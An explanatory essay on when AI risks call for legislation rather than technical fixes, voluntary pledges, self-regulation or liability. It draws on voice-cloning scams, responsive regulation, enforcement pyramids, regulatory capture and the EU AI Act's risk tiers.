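# When an AI risk calls for legislation rather than technical or voluntary fixes

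## From company pledges to statutes: the available tools

Governments can respond to a risk from artificial intelligence (AI) by leaving the problem to the engineers who build the systems, accepting public promises from companies, backing a code that an industry writes for itself, relying on courts to apply existing laws, or passing new ones. Scholars of regulation have compared these tools for decades in fields such as pollution, banking and broadcasting. AI has revived the comparison because companies release new systems quickly, legislatures work slowly, and the company that built a system usually knows far more about it than outsiders do.

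Regulation covers more than law. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (2019), the Australian consultant Roger Clarke defined it as "the exercise of control over the behaviours of entities", which includes even the governor that limits a steam engine's speed. He ranked regulatory tools by formality, from market pressure at the bottom to statutes at the top. The six that matter most for AI differ in who writes the rule and who can punish a breach.

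| Tool | Who writes the rule | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fix | The company that builds the product | Nobody; the company can remove the fix |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that makes the promise | No court or regulator, though customers and the press can react |
| Self-regulation | An industry body | The industry body, and only its own members |
| Co-regulation | Mostly the industry, within limits that the state sets | Usually a regulator |
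| Liability under existing law | Courts and earlier legislatures | A court, if an injured person sues |
| Legislation | A legislature, or an agency acting under its authority | Regulators, prosecutors or courts, depending on the statute |

### Voice cloning, tool by tool

Voice-cloning software learns how a person sounds from a recording and then speaks any text in that voice. The result is a deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that falsely shows a real person. Scammers use these clones in phone calls. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which a cloned voice convinced a mother that criminals were holding her child.

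Nobody knows how much such calls cost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported 2025 losses to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice can impersonate a relative, at over $5 million. That is a small part of the $893 million in losses from all 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, and it is probably too low, since people often cannot tell that AI played a part. The other available figure is $3.5 billion, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, counted in 2025 losses to impersonation scams, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group. That figure is certainly too high because it covers impersonation scams of every kind.

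A technical fix changes an AI system or its surroundings to reduce a harm without changing anyone's legal duties. For voice cloning, the obvious fix is a consent check, which blocks a clone until the speaker has agreed to it. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports examined Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four of them did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the researchers easily made clones from publicly accessible audio with four of the products, which had no technical mechanism to confirm that the speaker had consented.

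The stricter products also had weaknesses. Resemble AI required users to record in real time, but NBC Miami reported that the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required users to record a set consent statement, which is difficult to fake except with a clone from another service, so its check is only about as strong as those of its laxest competitor.

Some fixes lie outside the product. The marketing professor in Arshad's article recommends that every family agree on a safe word, which works against any cloning tool if a frightened parent remembers to ask for it. Engineers can also attach a record of where content came from and how it has changed, known as provenance. But an ordinary phone call delivers only sound, so the person who answers would never see the record.

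A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A voice-cloning company might promise never to copy a voice without the speaker's consent. It might break consumer law on deception if it lied about its safeguards, but it could normally withdraw the promise openly without breaking any law. Clarke expects little of rules that companies set for themselves, because the law obliges directors to put the company's interests first. In Clarke's view, such rules have much effect only where the people they protect have considerable power, or where the company fears that something more expensive will replace them. Voice cloning falls well short of the first condition, because the people who lose money to a cloned voice are mostly not customers of the company that made the software and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

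Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. The makers of cloning tools could form an association, adopt a code that requires a spoken consent statement, and expel any member that drops it. The threat of expulsion works only if companies value membership. Clarke describes how such codes decay. Marginal suppliers ignore them, responsible companies feel the competition and reduce their own commitment, and the code ends up as "camouflage" that holds off real regulation. Competition law also limits how tightly an industry can bind its members, because it exists to prevent cartels. A strong trade body that every company has reason to join can overcome some of these problems. Clarke saw no such body in AI, where many firms were small and short-lived. That description dates from 2019 and now fits voice-cloning start-ups better than the few very large companies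 that build the most capable models.

Under co-regulation, industry writes most of the rules and the state approves or enforces them. The cloning companies could draft the same code as before, but a regulator would have to approve it and could fine companies that broke it. In the version Clarke recommends for AI, a legislature sets the principles and sanctions and leaves the detail to a negotiating body. Companies sit on that body alongside the people the code should protect. For phone scams, that might mean groups that represent older people. The regulator keeps a reserve power to impose a code if the negotiators fail to agree.

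Clarke concedes that working examples are hard to find. Australian regulators administer enforceable codes for broadcasting, telecommunications and banking, but Clarke says these offer "a veneer of regulation" without controlling the conduct that the public objects to. Clarke blames unenforced terms and a drafting process that shuts out weaker parties. The recommendation therefore rests much more on what better-designed co-regulation could do than on its record.

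Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which injured people enforce through lawsuits. A family that lost its savings to a scam using a cloned voice could sue the software company for negligence, arguing that a careful company would have checked for the speaker's consent. Because no legislature needs to act first, *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* treats liability and existing statutes as the status quo against which to compare new rules. The paper is by a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. Liability applies whether or not a company has made a pledge or joined a code. But it comes only after the harm, depends on someone suing, and is hard to predict when courts must apply an old doctrine to a new product. Clarke points out that the courts may also be too slow or too expensive to help victims.

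Public authorities can also enforce older laws. Phone fraud was a crime before voice cloning existed, and federal prosecutors have charged three men over a $129 million scheme to impersonate executives with AI, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026). It is less clear whether older laws also apply to the company that made the tool. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, alleging that it engages in an unfair and deceptive practice by verifying consent with little more than a checkbox. The request does not settle whether a checkbox is lawful.

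Legislation is a statute, or a set of rules an agency makes under one, that binds everyone it covers whether or not they agree. A statute could forbid any company to offer a voice clone without verified consent. An agency can both enforce existing law and make new rules. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a request that the FTC use its existing powers against companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams and resume work on a rule about the impersonation of individuals. An enforcement case would bind the company it was brought against, while a rule would bind every company within its scope, including those that had never attracted a complaint.

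### The forms that legislation takes

Statutes vary in what they demand, and NAIAC gives examples of most of the forms. Some ban a use of AI, as several American cities have done with police facial recognition. Others impose a disclosure duty, as in Illinois, where employers must tell job applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews. A testing duty requires a company to examine its product or let someone else do so. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For general-purpose AI, the usual test is a model evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do, to find dangers before or after release.

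A licence goes further because it requires permission before acting. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar tool, approval before sale, and NAIAC reported in 2023 that it had approved more than 500 medical devices that involve AI. Some proposals would require licences for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. A legislature can also change who pays for harm without restricting conduct. Clarke suggests strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of carelessness, for the operators of drones and driverless cars, reasoning that they would then assess risks more carefully. A legislature can also give a regulator the power to write and enforce rules later, as the FTC does for consumer privacy.

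These forms would produce quite different laws on voice cloning. One legislature might ban cloning a voice without consent, while another might require a notice at the start of any call that uses a synthetic voice. Companies might have to test whether a played-back recording passes their consent check, or obtain a licence before selling a cloning tool. Victims might gain a right to recover losses from the toolmaker. A legislature might also give an agency authority to choose among all of these measures.

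A policy tool has to suit the harm it is meant to address. NAIAC gives the example of a tax on energy-intensive computing, which makes sense if the worry is pollution. If the worry is that AI systems make mistakes, the same tax could make those mistakes harder to find and correct, because doing so may take more computing.

Moving from lawsuits to a statute can also have drawbacks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, law professor Margot Kaminski examines what she calls risk regulation, which imposes duties such as impact assessments and audits to reduce harm, mostly in advance. She argues that it works best on harms that can be counted, and that it usually assumes the technology will be used, so the question becomes how to fix the technology and seldom whether to do without it. Risk regulation also rarely compensates anyone. If a cloning company were fined for a missing consent check, the money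 would go to the state, and the defrauded family would not recover its loss unless the statute or the courts also gave it a claim.

A law may make a technical fix compulsory. Clarke borrows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's terms "West Coast code" for the software that constrains what people can do and "East Coast code" for statutes. A statute that required every cloning service to use a recorded consent statement would leave Descript's software much as it is, but its competitors could no longer attract users by skipping the check. A scammer would have to find a service outside the law's reach.

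In practice, the choice is therefore often which tools to combine. A statute might require a reliable consent check and an industry standard might define what counts as reliable, while a regulator issues fines and courts compensate victims. NAIAC observes that many schemes "mix, match, and combine" in this way. Clarke cites research by the regulatory scholars Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair, who concluded that voluntary measures generally work only alongside binding ones.

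### The problem of timing

A government must also decide when to use these tools. The timing is difficult because of a problem called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but may write a bad rule because it does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive, so the harm may become entrenched.

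Voice cloning shows the risks of legislating too early and too late. When a convincing copy took long studio recordings, a legislature might sensibly have regulated the recording session. The Consumer Federation of America says that Speechify's tool needs only seconds of audio, so such a law would now miss most clones. But by the time Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services, all six were open to the public, four made custom clones for free, and people were using such tools for ordinary work such as audio editing and narration. Any strict rule would now affect those users too.

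NAIAC explains why early rules go wrong. A law about AI has to define what it covers and needs some way to measure the harm it targets, and both are hard while the technology is still changing. For example, developers commonly fine-tune a general model, or train it further for a particular use, and it is unclear whether each round of fine-tuning should trigger a law's requirements again. For medical devices, the FDA has proposed letting manufacturers get a plan for future software changes approved in advance, so that they don't need a new approval each time.

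In practice, governments more often act too late than too early. Clarke observes that parliaments seldom act before companies deploy a new technology, partly because legislators do not understand it, would rather encourage new business than restrain it, and are lobbied more effectively by innovative companies than by consumers. Regulatory theory offers governments two main aids. The enforcement pyramid ranks responses from persuasion up to severe sanctions, and proportionality requires that a rule works, is no more intrusive than necessary, and does more good than harm. Neither removes the dilemma of when to act, since a government that tries persuasion first and finds that it fails will legislate later than it otherwise would have.

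## Responsive and smart regulation: start soft, escalate on failure

The advice to try persuasion first and coercion later owes much of its influence to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). Ayres is a law professor and economist, and Braithwaite is a criminologist who had studied how coal, drug and nursing-home companies deal with inspectors. Scholars and officials at the time disagreed about whether companies obey the law only when they fear punishment or whether friendly advice is usually enough. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each side was right about some managers some of the time, and that inspectors often cannot tell in advance which kind of manager they are dealing with. They therefore recommended a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates at first, gets tough with a company that exploits this, and cooperates again once the company reforms.

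### Two pyramids

The book describes two pyramids. The pyramid of sanctions ranks what a regulator can do to one firm. Most cases end at the base, where an inspector explains the rule and asks the firm to follow it. A firm that keeps refusing gets a warning letter, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally loses its licence. The pyramid of regimes ranks the ways a state can govern a whole industry.

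| | Pyramid of sanctions | Pyramid of regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One firm | A whole industry |
| Who escalates | A regulator | A government, usually through a new statute |
| Steps, from the base up | Persuasion, warning letter, civil penalty, criminal penalty, licence suspension, licence revocation | Self-regulation, enforced self-regulation, command regulation with discretionary punishment, command regulation with nondiscretionary punishment |

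Only the pyramid of regimes bears directly on when to legislate. The pyramid of sanctions mostly applies after a legislature has acted, because an agency needs a statute before it can fine a company or revoke its licence. For example, a company needs no licence to sell voice-cloning software in the United States, so no agency can threaten to suspend one.

In *The regulatory state and beyond*, the legal scholar Colin Scott describes some partial exceptions, British watchdogs that had no formal power to punish the public bodies they oversaw, including the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office. They gave advice, then warnings, and then let the press name the offenders. This works only on organisations that care about bad publicity.

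The pyramid of regimes starts with self-regulation because it costs taxpayers and companies least when it works. Ayres and Braithwaite expected many industries to abuse it, so the state must make clear that it will move to stricter regulation if they do.

The next step is enforced self-regulation, a form of co-regulation devised by Braithwaite in which each company writes rules to suit its own business. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back, and public-interest groups can comment on the drafts. The company pays for its own inspectors, and the state audits how independent and tough they are. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. If managers overrule the compliance director, the director must report it to the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime.

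Ayres and Braithwaite thought that having companies write their own rules would suit fast-changing industries. When researchers discover a new danger, a legislature may need years to draft a single rule for all firms, but a regulator could order each company to write its own new rule at once. Companies that feared the cost would submit weak drafts and argue over them, but the others would already be following better rules. Small firms could not afford their own inspectors, so the state would still have to inspect them.

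The next step up is command regulation, in which the state writes the rules itself. Officials may decide case by case whether to punish a breach, but at the top step they must punish every breach they find. Ayres and Braithwaite compare the top step to an army burning the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows it cannot retreat. Each step up gives the state more power to compel, but makes the rules less flexible and relations more hostile.

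### Why persuasion comes first

Punishing companies takes a lot of time and money. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes by habit will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also teaches companies to hunt for loopholes, and the rules the state writes to close them contain loopholes of their own. Managers who take some pride in running a safe workplace resent an inspector who treats them as crooks, and stop volunteering information. In industries where the technology changes quickly, written rules fall out of date and inspectors have to rely on persuasion.

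Pure persuasion also fails, because some companies will take advantage of it and the rest will notice. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. These percentages are one official's impression of a wartime economy and deserve little trust, but his reasoning explains why visibly punishing a few companies might matter to others that would never cheat first.

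### The game in numbers

The political scientist John Scholz gave the theory a mathematical basis in 1984 by modelling regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither cheats than if both do. Scholz's example is a factory that emits sulphur. If the factory invents a cleaner process and the agency overlooks technical breaches, emissions fall by 100 tons and the firm pays $2 million. If the agency enforces every detail and the firm does the legal minimum, emissions fall by only 75 tons and the firm pays $3 million.

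Each side is tempted to take advantage of the other. The firm can cut its cost to $1 million by evading an agency that trusts it. The agency can wait until the firm has paid for its new process and then demand the legally required equipment as well.

Simpler numbers show when cooperation survives. Suppose that in each round a firm gains 5 by evading a regulator that trusts it, 3 by cooperating, and 1 once the regulator has withdrawn its trust for good. If there is only one round, the firm evades and takes 5. If there are many, the choice depends on how much weight it gives the next round compared with the present one. At a weight of 0.5, cooperating is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. Evading is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which also adds up to 6. So the firm has reason to cooperate if its weight is 0.5 or more, and to evade if it is less. The general rule is:

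weight ≥ (gain from evading − gain from cooperating) ÷ (gain from evading − gain after losing trust)

Here that is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.5. Scholz's dollar figures happen to give the same answer.

The weight is how much the firm values later money relative to money now, multiplied by how likely it thinks another round is. A firm that values next year's dollar at 95 cents and sees an even chance that the regulator will ever return has a weight of 0.475, so it evades. Small changes to the rules of the game also move the threshold a long way.

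| Version of the game | Lowest weight at which the firm cooperates |
|---|---|
| The regulator detects every evasion and never trusts the firm again | 0.50 |
| The regulator forgives the firm after one round of good behaviour, in which the firm gains 0 | 0.67 |
| Lost trust leaves the firm with 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.80 |
| The regulator detects only one evasion in ten, and then never trusts the firm again | 0.91 |
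| Lost trust leaves the firm with 3 or more | None: the firm always evades |

If a regulator forgives violations, a cynical firm can cheat, make amends and cheat again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that risk because they expect that a second chance will strengthen the managers who want to obey. Detecting violations matters even more, and it is harder with AI because outsiders have a limited view of the systems.

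If a firm will not deal with the regulator again, future dealings carry no weight, and persuasion fails if the firm cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a traveller who breaks customs rules in a foreign country and will not return. A start-up that expects to close within the year is in a similar position, and Clarke thought many AI firms were short-lived.

The last row of the table shows a sanction too weak to deter. A very severe sanction can also fail to deter. If an agency's only power is to take a television station off the air, it will rarely dare to do so, and the station knows this. Scott calls this a "broken pyramid", with a large gap between warnings and the next step. He offers Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007 as a better design. Under that act, a regulator can issue a compliance notice, obtain a written undertaking, seek a prohibition order,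 impose a fixed payment or prosecute.

Some regulators rely on bluffing. Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors worked hard to make prosecution sound terrible, even though the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such bluffing could last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

The threat of escalation is harder to use against a whole industry than against one firm. A firm that breaks its industry's code keeps the whole gain, while its competitors share the burden of any statute that follows. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore rely on trade associations to discipline members whose conduct would lead to a law binding everyone. That requires an association with some power over its members, and a legislature that the industry expects to return to the subject. An industry may reasonably doubt that it will, because legislatures have many other things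 to do.

### Regulatory capture

So far we have assumed that the regulator wants to punish evasion. Under regulatory capture, it instead serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that the conditions that help cooperation also help capture, because both need the same people to meet repeatedly. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had compared 96 Australian agencies and found that they prosecuted less when they oversaw a small number of firms in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. Healthy trust and capture would explain this pattern equally well. An agency set up to oversee the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models would also fit the pattern.

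The game can also model capture. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a captured agency as one that counts the firm's gains partly as its own. Suppose the agency's payoffs mirror the firm's: 5, 3 and 1 as before, and 0 when it trusts a firm that evades. An honest agency punishes an evader because it gets 1 for punishing and 0 for trusting. An agency that gives the firm's interests a weight of one fifth values the same evasion at 5 × 0.2, or 1, so it no longer prefers to punish. With any higher weight, it prefers to let the evasion continue, and the firm can evade indefinitely.

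Ayres and Braithwaite add that some sympathy can help, because an agency that cares about a firm's costs will not demand new equipment after the firm has paid for its own solution. In this example, however, that benefit begins only when the agency gives those costs a weight above two fifths, and by then it has stopped punishing anyone.

Their remedy is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the regulator's dealings with firms. The group sees what the regulator sees, sits in on negotiations, and can sue under the same statute if the regulator does nothing. A firm would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, and rival groups would be ready to expose the group if it sold out. The simplest example is a union safety representative who accompanies the inspector around a factory.

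Ayres and Braithwaite call their general case for tripartism purely theoretical and concede that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has neither power nor information. Families who have lost money to voice-cloning scams have no union to represent them, so a government would have to find or fund someone who can. Scott raises the opposite worry, that an overzealous group could wreck a regulator's patient approach by suing too early.

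### Smart regulation

Grabosky went on to write *Smart Regulation* (1998) with Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair, mainly about pollution. They kept the idea of escalation but expanded who can do it. Gunningham and Sinclair's later summary, also called *Smart regulation*, describes a pyramid with three faces. The state escalates on one face, an industry body on another, and outsiders such as customers, insurers, banks and campaign groups on the third. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests, works almost entirely on the third face, and its ultimate sanction is a consumer boycott. Pressure can also cross from one face to another. For example, a government might require factories to publish their emissions and leave investors and environmental groups to punish the worst polluters.

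The second idea is that policymakers should use the fewest tools that will do the job and check that they work together. A voluntary programme works well on top of a legal limit on emissions, because willing firms can go further and the rest must still meet the limit. It adds little to a law that requires one particular machine, since a firm either installs the machine or doesn't. A tax on emissions works badly alongside such a law, because the tax is meant to let each firm find its own cheapest way to cut emissions.

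Some tools that clash when used together can still work in sequence, with one held in reserve. Gunningham and Sinclair recommend using triggers for this, which are conditions fixed in advance that start an escalation when met. A government might announce that it will introduce a compulsory consent check for voice cloning unless nine in ten services have a working one by a certain date. Fixing the condition in advance also makes the threat more believable, because the industry cannot miss the target and then negotiate over whether it has failed, though the government still has to follow through.

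Controlled escalation is not always possible. Some tools cannot be adjusted in response to one firm's behaviour, and sometimes nobody has a sanction for the middle or top of the pyramid. Gunningham and Sinclair say governments should fill such gaps, by acting themselves or helping others to act.

Even where gradual escalation is possible, they make two exceptions. Gradual escalation is wrong where there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. It also suits only parties who deal with each other repeatedly, so a tougher first response may be justified where the regulator has only one chance to influence the conduct, as with small employers whom inspectors hardly ever visit.

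The exception for a single chance follows from the game, since a firm with no next round has no reason to cooperate. The exception for catastrophe exists because tit-for-tat always lets a firm evade the rules once before the regulator responds. That is tolerable when the harm is a week of dirty water. When the first failure could kill thousands of people, a regulator that waits for it would act too late, however much the company values its future. Both exceptions are reasons to start higher on the pyramid of regimes, with a law in force before anything goes wrong.

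### What happened when industries regulated themselves

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews he had conducted and found that safety practice had been appalling before the accident and that INPO did a great deal to change it. As the book's title suggests, INPO could do this because every operator had a stake in how the others behaved, since an accident at any one plant would turn the public against them all.

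Even so, some plants ignored INPO. Gunningham and Sinclair describe how INPO tried to get one laggard to improve through education, pressure from other operators and increasingly threatening letters. After five frustrating years, it turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which could threaten criminal penalties and close the plant. They conclude that this "gorilla in the closet" secured the scheme's success and that co-regulation would be a more accurate name for it.

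INPO is therefore weak evidence for leaving an industry alone. It could spend five years on persuasion partly because the NRC had a statute, licences and inspectors the whole time. A government that relied on a body like INPO to oversee a dangerous technology, without a regulator like the NRC behind it, would be ignoring the exception for catastrophic risk.

Some critics also thought the NRC trusted the industry too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the American watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had given in to pressure and left the industry to regulate itself. POGO was campaigning, and the officials it quotes were speaking about the 1980s. But close contact between regulator and industry also made INPO's final escalation possible, roughly as Ayres and Braithwaite's account of capture would predict.

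The chemical industry tried self-regulation without such a backstop. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, whose codes of conduct were a condition of membership in their trade association. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other chemical firms using toxic-emissions data. It found no sign that the programme had sped up improvement, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than non-members. The association had no explicit sanctions for members who fell short, which leaves room for the free-riding that the game predicts. Because firms chose whether to join, the comparison can't show how members would have behaved without the programme, but it does suggest that signing up to a code is poor evidence of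 good conduct.

Research on the pyramid of sanctions supports the theory somewhat more. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested it directly in a 2009 paper, using Australian businesses' dealings with the national competition and consumer regulator. In a review of enforcement strategies, Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, finds "qualified evidence" for responsive enforcement, with tit-for-tat changing behaviour more than attitudes. The weaker effect on attitudes counts against Ayres and Braithwaite's hope that fair treatment would teach companies to want to comply. Gunningham adds that the method suits large firms that inspectors visit often, and becomes less practical as visits become less frequent. Tests like Nielsen and Parker's also concern an agency that already had its legal powers, so they provide little evidence on whether a government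 should rely on an industry code before passing a law.

In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (2019), a theoretical article that draws on field studies of why people comply, Stig Gezelius argues that tit-for-tat enforcement is most likely to work where the law matches what people already think is right. An inspector who appeals to people's conscience needs them to agree with the law at least in part.

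### Criticisms and replies

In the best-known criticism, *Really responsive regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue that a regulator should respond to much more than whether a firm is cooperating. It should also consider how the firm understands the rules, which other institutions influence it, how different tools interact, and whether the whole regime is working. A firm may break a rule because it is incompetent, and a larger fine will not fix that. A pyramid also doesn't help much with finding breaches. One of their examples is a British government department that was less able to adjust its inspections because it used its staff rigidly.

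Ayres and Braithwaite had partly anticipated this. In their 1992 book, they denied that any one solution is best everywhere and advised sending a consultant to an incompetent firm. Braithwaite has since described flexible listening as more fundamental to the theory than the pyramid. Later versions include a pyramid of supports, which rewards good conduct, and a pyramid of "networked escalation" for poor countries whose governments cannot stand up to a large corporation alone. Gunningham and Sinclair, whose own theory drew similar objections, welcomed a proposal to limit the choice of tools to those a country's institutions can handle.

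These replies make the theory more sensible but harder to test. If being responsive means doing whatever suits the circumstances, a defender can blame any failure on the regulator for not being responsive enough.

Lawyers object that tit-for-tat treats identical breaches differently, depending on how the firm behaves afterwards. Scott answers that agencies should publish their enforcement policies and practices, so that firms know in advance what will happen if they resist.

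In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) suggests that practitioners liked the pyramid because it justified the professional freedom they wanted, and that scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without arguing about politics. He complains that the larger questions Ayres and Braithwaite had raised in their book, about how a democracy should control business, dropped out of the discussion.

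Scott largely agrees and has withdrawn an earlier criticism that Braithwaite put too much emphasis on the state, attributing it to a partial reading of the book. Scott judges that governments and agencies widely adopted the pyramid of sanctions, while the pyramid of regimes had much less effect. This may be because specialist agencies can absorb a new idea more easily than legislatures, which often feel they must pass something to show that they are in control. Scott also finds that European governments tend to write rules without properly weighing the alternatives.

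Gunningham and Sinclair see the opposite problem in governments that stay at the bottom of the pyramid for fear of offending business. Both problems can occur, in different governments or in one government on different subjects. Neither follows the step-by-step escalation that the theory recommends.

Scott's best example of escalation working as intended is advertising. British advertisers began to regulate themselves in the early 1960s, after a popular book exposed the industry's techniques. They strengthened their system over the following decades, often because governments encouraged them and threatened to legislate if they stopped.

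## Risk proportionality and how much evidence to wait for

The enforcement pyramid gives the order in which a government might try its tools, but little help with how strict a rule should be for a particular danger or how much the government should know about it before acting. Risk-based regulation and the legal test of proportionality both address strictness, and the European Union (EU) built its AI Act of 2024 on both. How much evidence to wait for is more contested, and the answer depends heavily on whether waiting would produce more.

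### Risk-based regulation and proportionality

A regulator that oversees thousands of firms cannot watch them all equally closely. Under risk-based regulation, it assesses how much harm each firm or activity could do and focuses its effort where the risk is greatest. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the approach's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought heavy regulation was holding industry back.

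Fry draws on a 2010 article in which Black and Baldwin identified five tasks that any such system involves. For voice cloning, a regulator would have to:

1. Define who or what is at risk, such as the people who receive scam calls, the people whose voices scammers copy, or both.
2. Set the level of risk it will tolerate.
3. Assess the risk from each service, perhaps by testing whether a played-back recording passes its consent check.
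4. Sort the services into categories.
5. Link each category to rules and staff, so that the riskiest services get the most inspections.

In risk-based regulation, only the risk assessment is mainly technical. Australia's financial regulator, which has used this approach since 1999, openly acknowledges that it can make failures less likely but cannot prevent them all. European meat inspectors have an easier job because they can test for the bacteria that make people ill. Fry argues that some AI harms are unlike either case because nobody can calculate their probability or impact, and that the choice of which risks to count tends to favour people who already have influence.

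Proportionality comes from constitutional and administrative law, and courts usually test it in three steps. They ask whether a measure is suitable for a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well, and whether its benefits justify its burdens.

A total ban on voice cloning would probably be a suitable way to reduce scams, but it would not be necessary if a compulsory check for the speaker's consent prevented just as many. The check might be unsuitable if scammers could get past it with a recording, as testers did with Resemble AI's. If the check worked, a court would still have to compare the scams prevented with the burden on audiobook narrators and other honest users.

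European courts rarely overturn a major law for being disproportionate. In the Fedesa case of 1990, the animal-medicine industry challenged a European ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, arguing that the ban had no scientific basis. The European Court of Justice upheld it and said it would strike down such a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate. Proportionality therefore matters most while officials are drafting a law. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the EU's treaties also require drafters to keep burdens to a minimum and in proportion to the law's aim.

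### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act matches the strictness of its rules to the risk of each use of AI.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | A ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Hiring, education, policing, border control; safety components of products such as medical devices | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
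| Limited risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Disclosure, including labelling duties | 2 August 2026 for most duties |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Nothing, though the Act encourages voluntary codes | None |

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025.

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had never published a method for calculating it. Instead, legislators judged how risky each kind of use typically was and listed the high-risk ones in the Act's Annex III.

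Ebers, a law professor whose paper had support from the technology-industry association CCIA Europe, argues that these lists are largely arbitrary. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then show that it poses no serious risk. A robot that chats with elderly people in care may escape the high-risk rules, even though it could affect their health. CCIA Europe has an obvious interest in the first complaint, but the Commission itself admitted in 2021 that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations.

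Sorting by category also usually lets a company tell which rules apply before it builds anything, and it lets a legislature act on harms that nobody has yet measured. Gasiola and colleagues describe the Act's method as "severity-first", meaning that the severity of a harm comes first and its probability later, if at all. This avoids a problem with multiplying probability by severity, which can rank a terrible but unlikely harm below a frequent nuisance.

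Measured risk also depends on what one counts. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once per million conversations. The risk per conversation is tiny, but a company that hosts ten million conversations a year should expect about ten such cases.

These choices matter because the Act lets companies assess some risks themselves. A provider whose system falls under Annex III can declare that the system poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk rules. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever definition gives the lowest score. For example, a company that estimated probability only from recorded incidents could get an estimate of zero by recording very few of them. The provider must register the system and keep a written assessment that authorities can demand, though the EU shortened the registration form in 2026.

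Even a system that follows the high-risk rules will carry some risk, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised a draft that required companies to reduce risk "as far as possible", arguing that this was unworkable and disproportionate and would tempt companies to stop reducing risk wherever it suited them. It preferred a reasonableness standard, under which companies would have to justify their decisions openly by their costs and benefits. The final Act requires providers to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, but still leaves them to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

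Ebers also complains that the Act ignores the benefits of AI. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it, which could help a diagnostic system that is hard to explain but more accurate than the alternatives. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off. Gasiola and colleagues think that benefits do count, and cite the Act's exceptions as evidence. For example, an employer generally may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, but may do so for medical or safety reasons.

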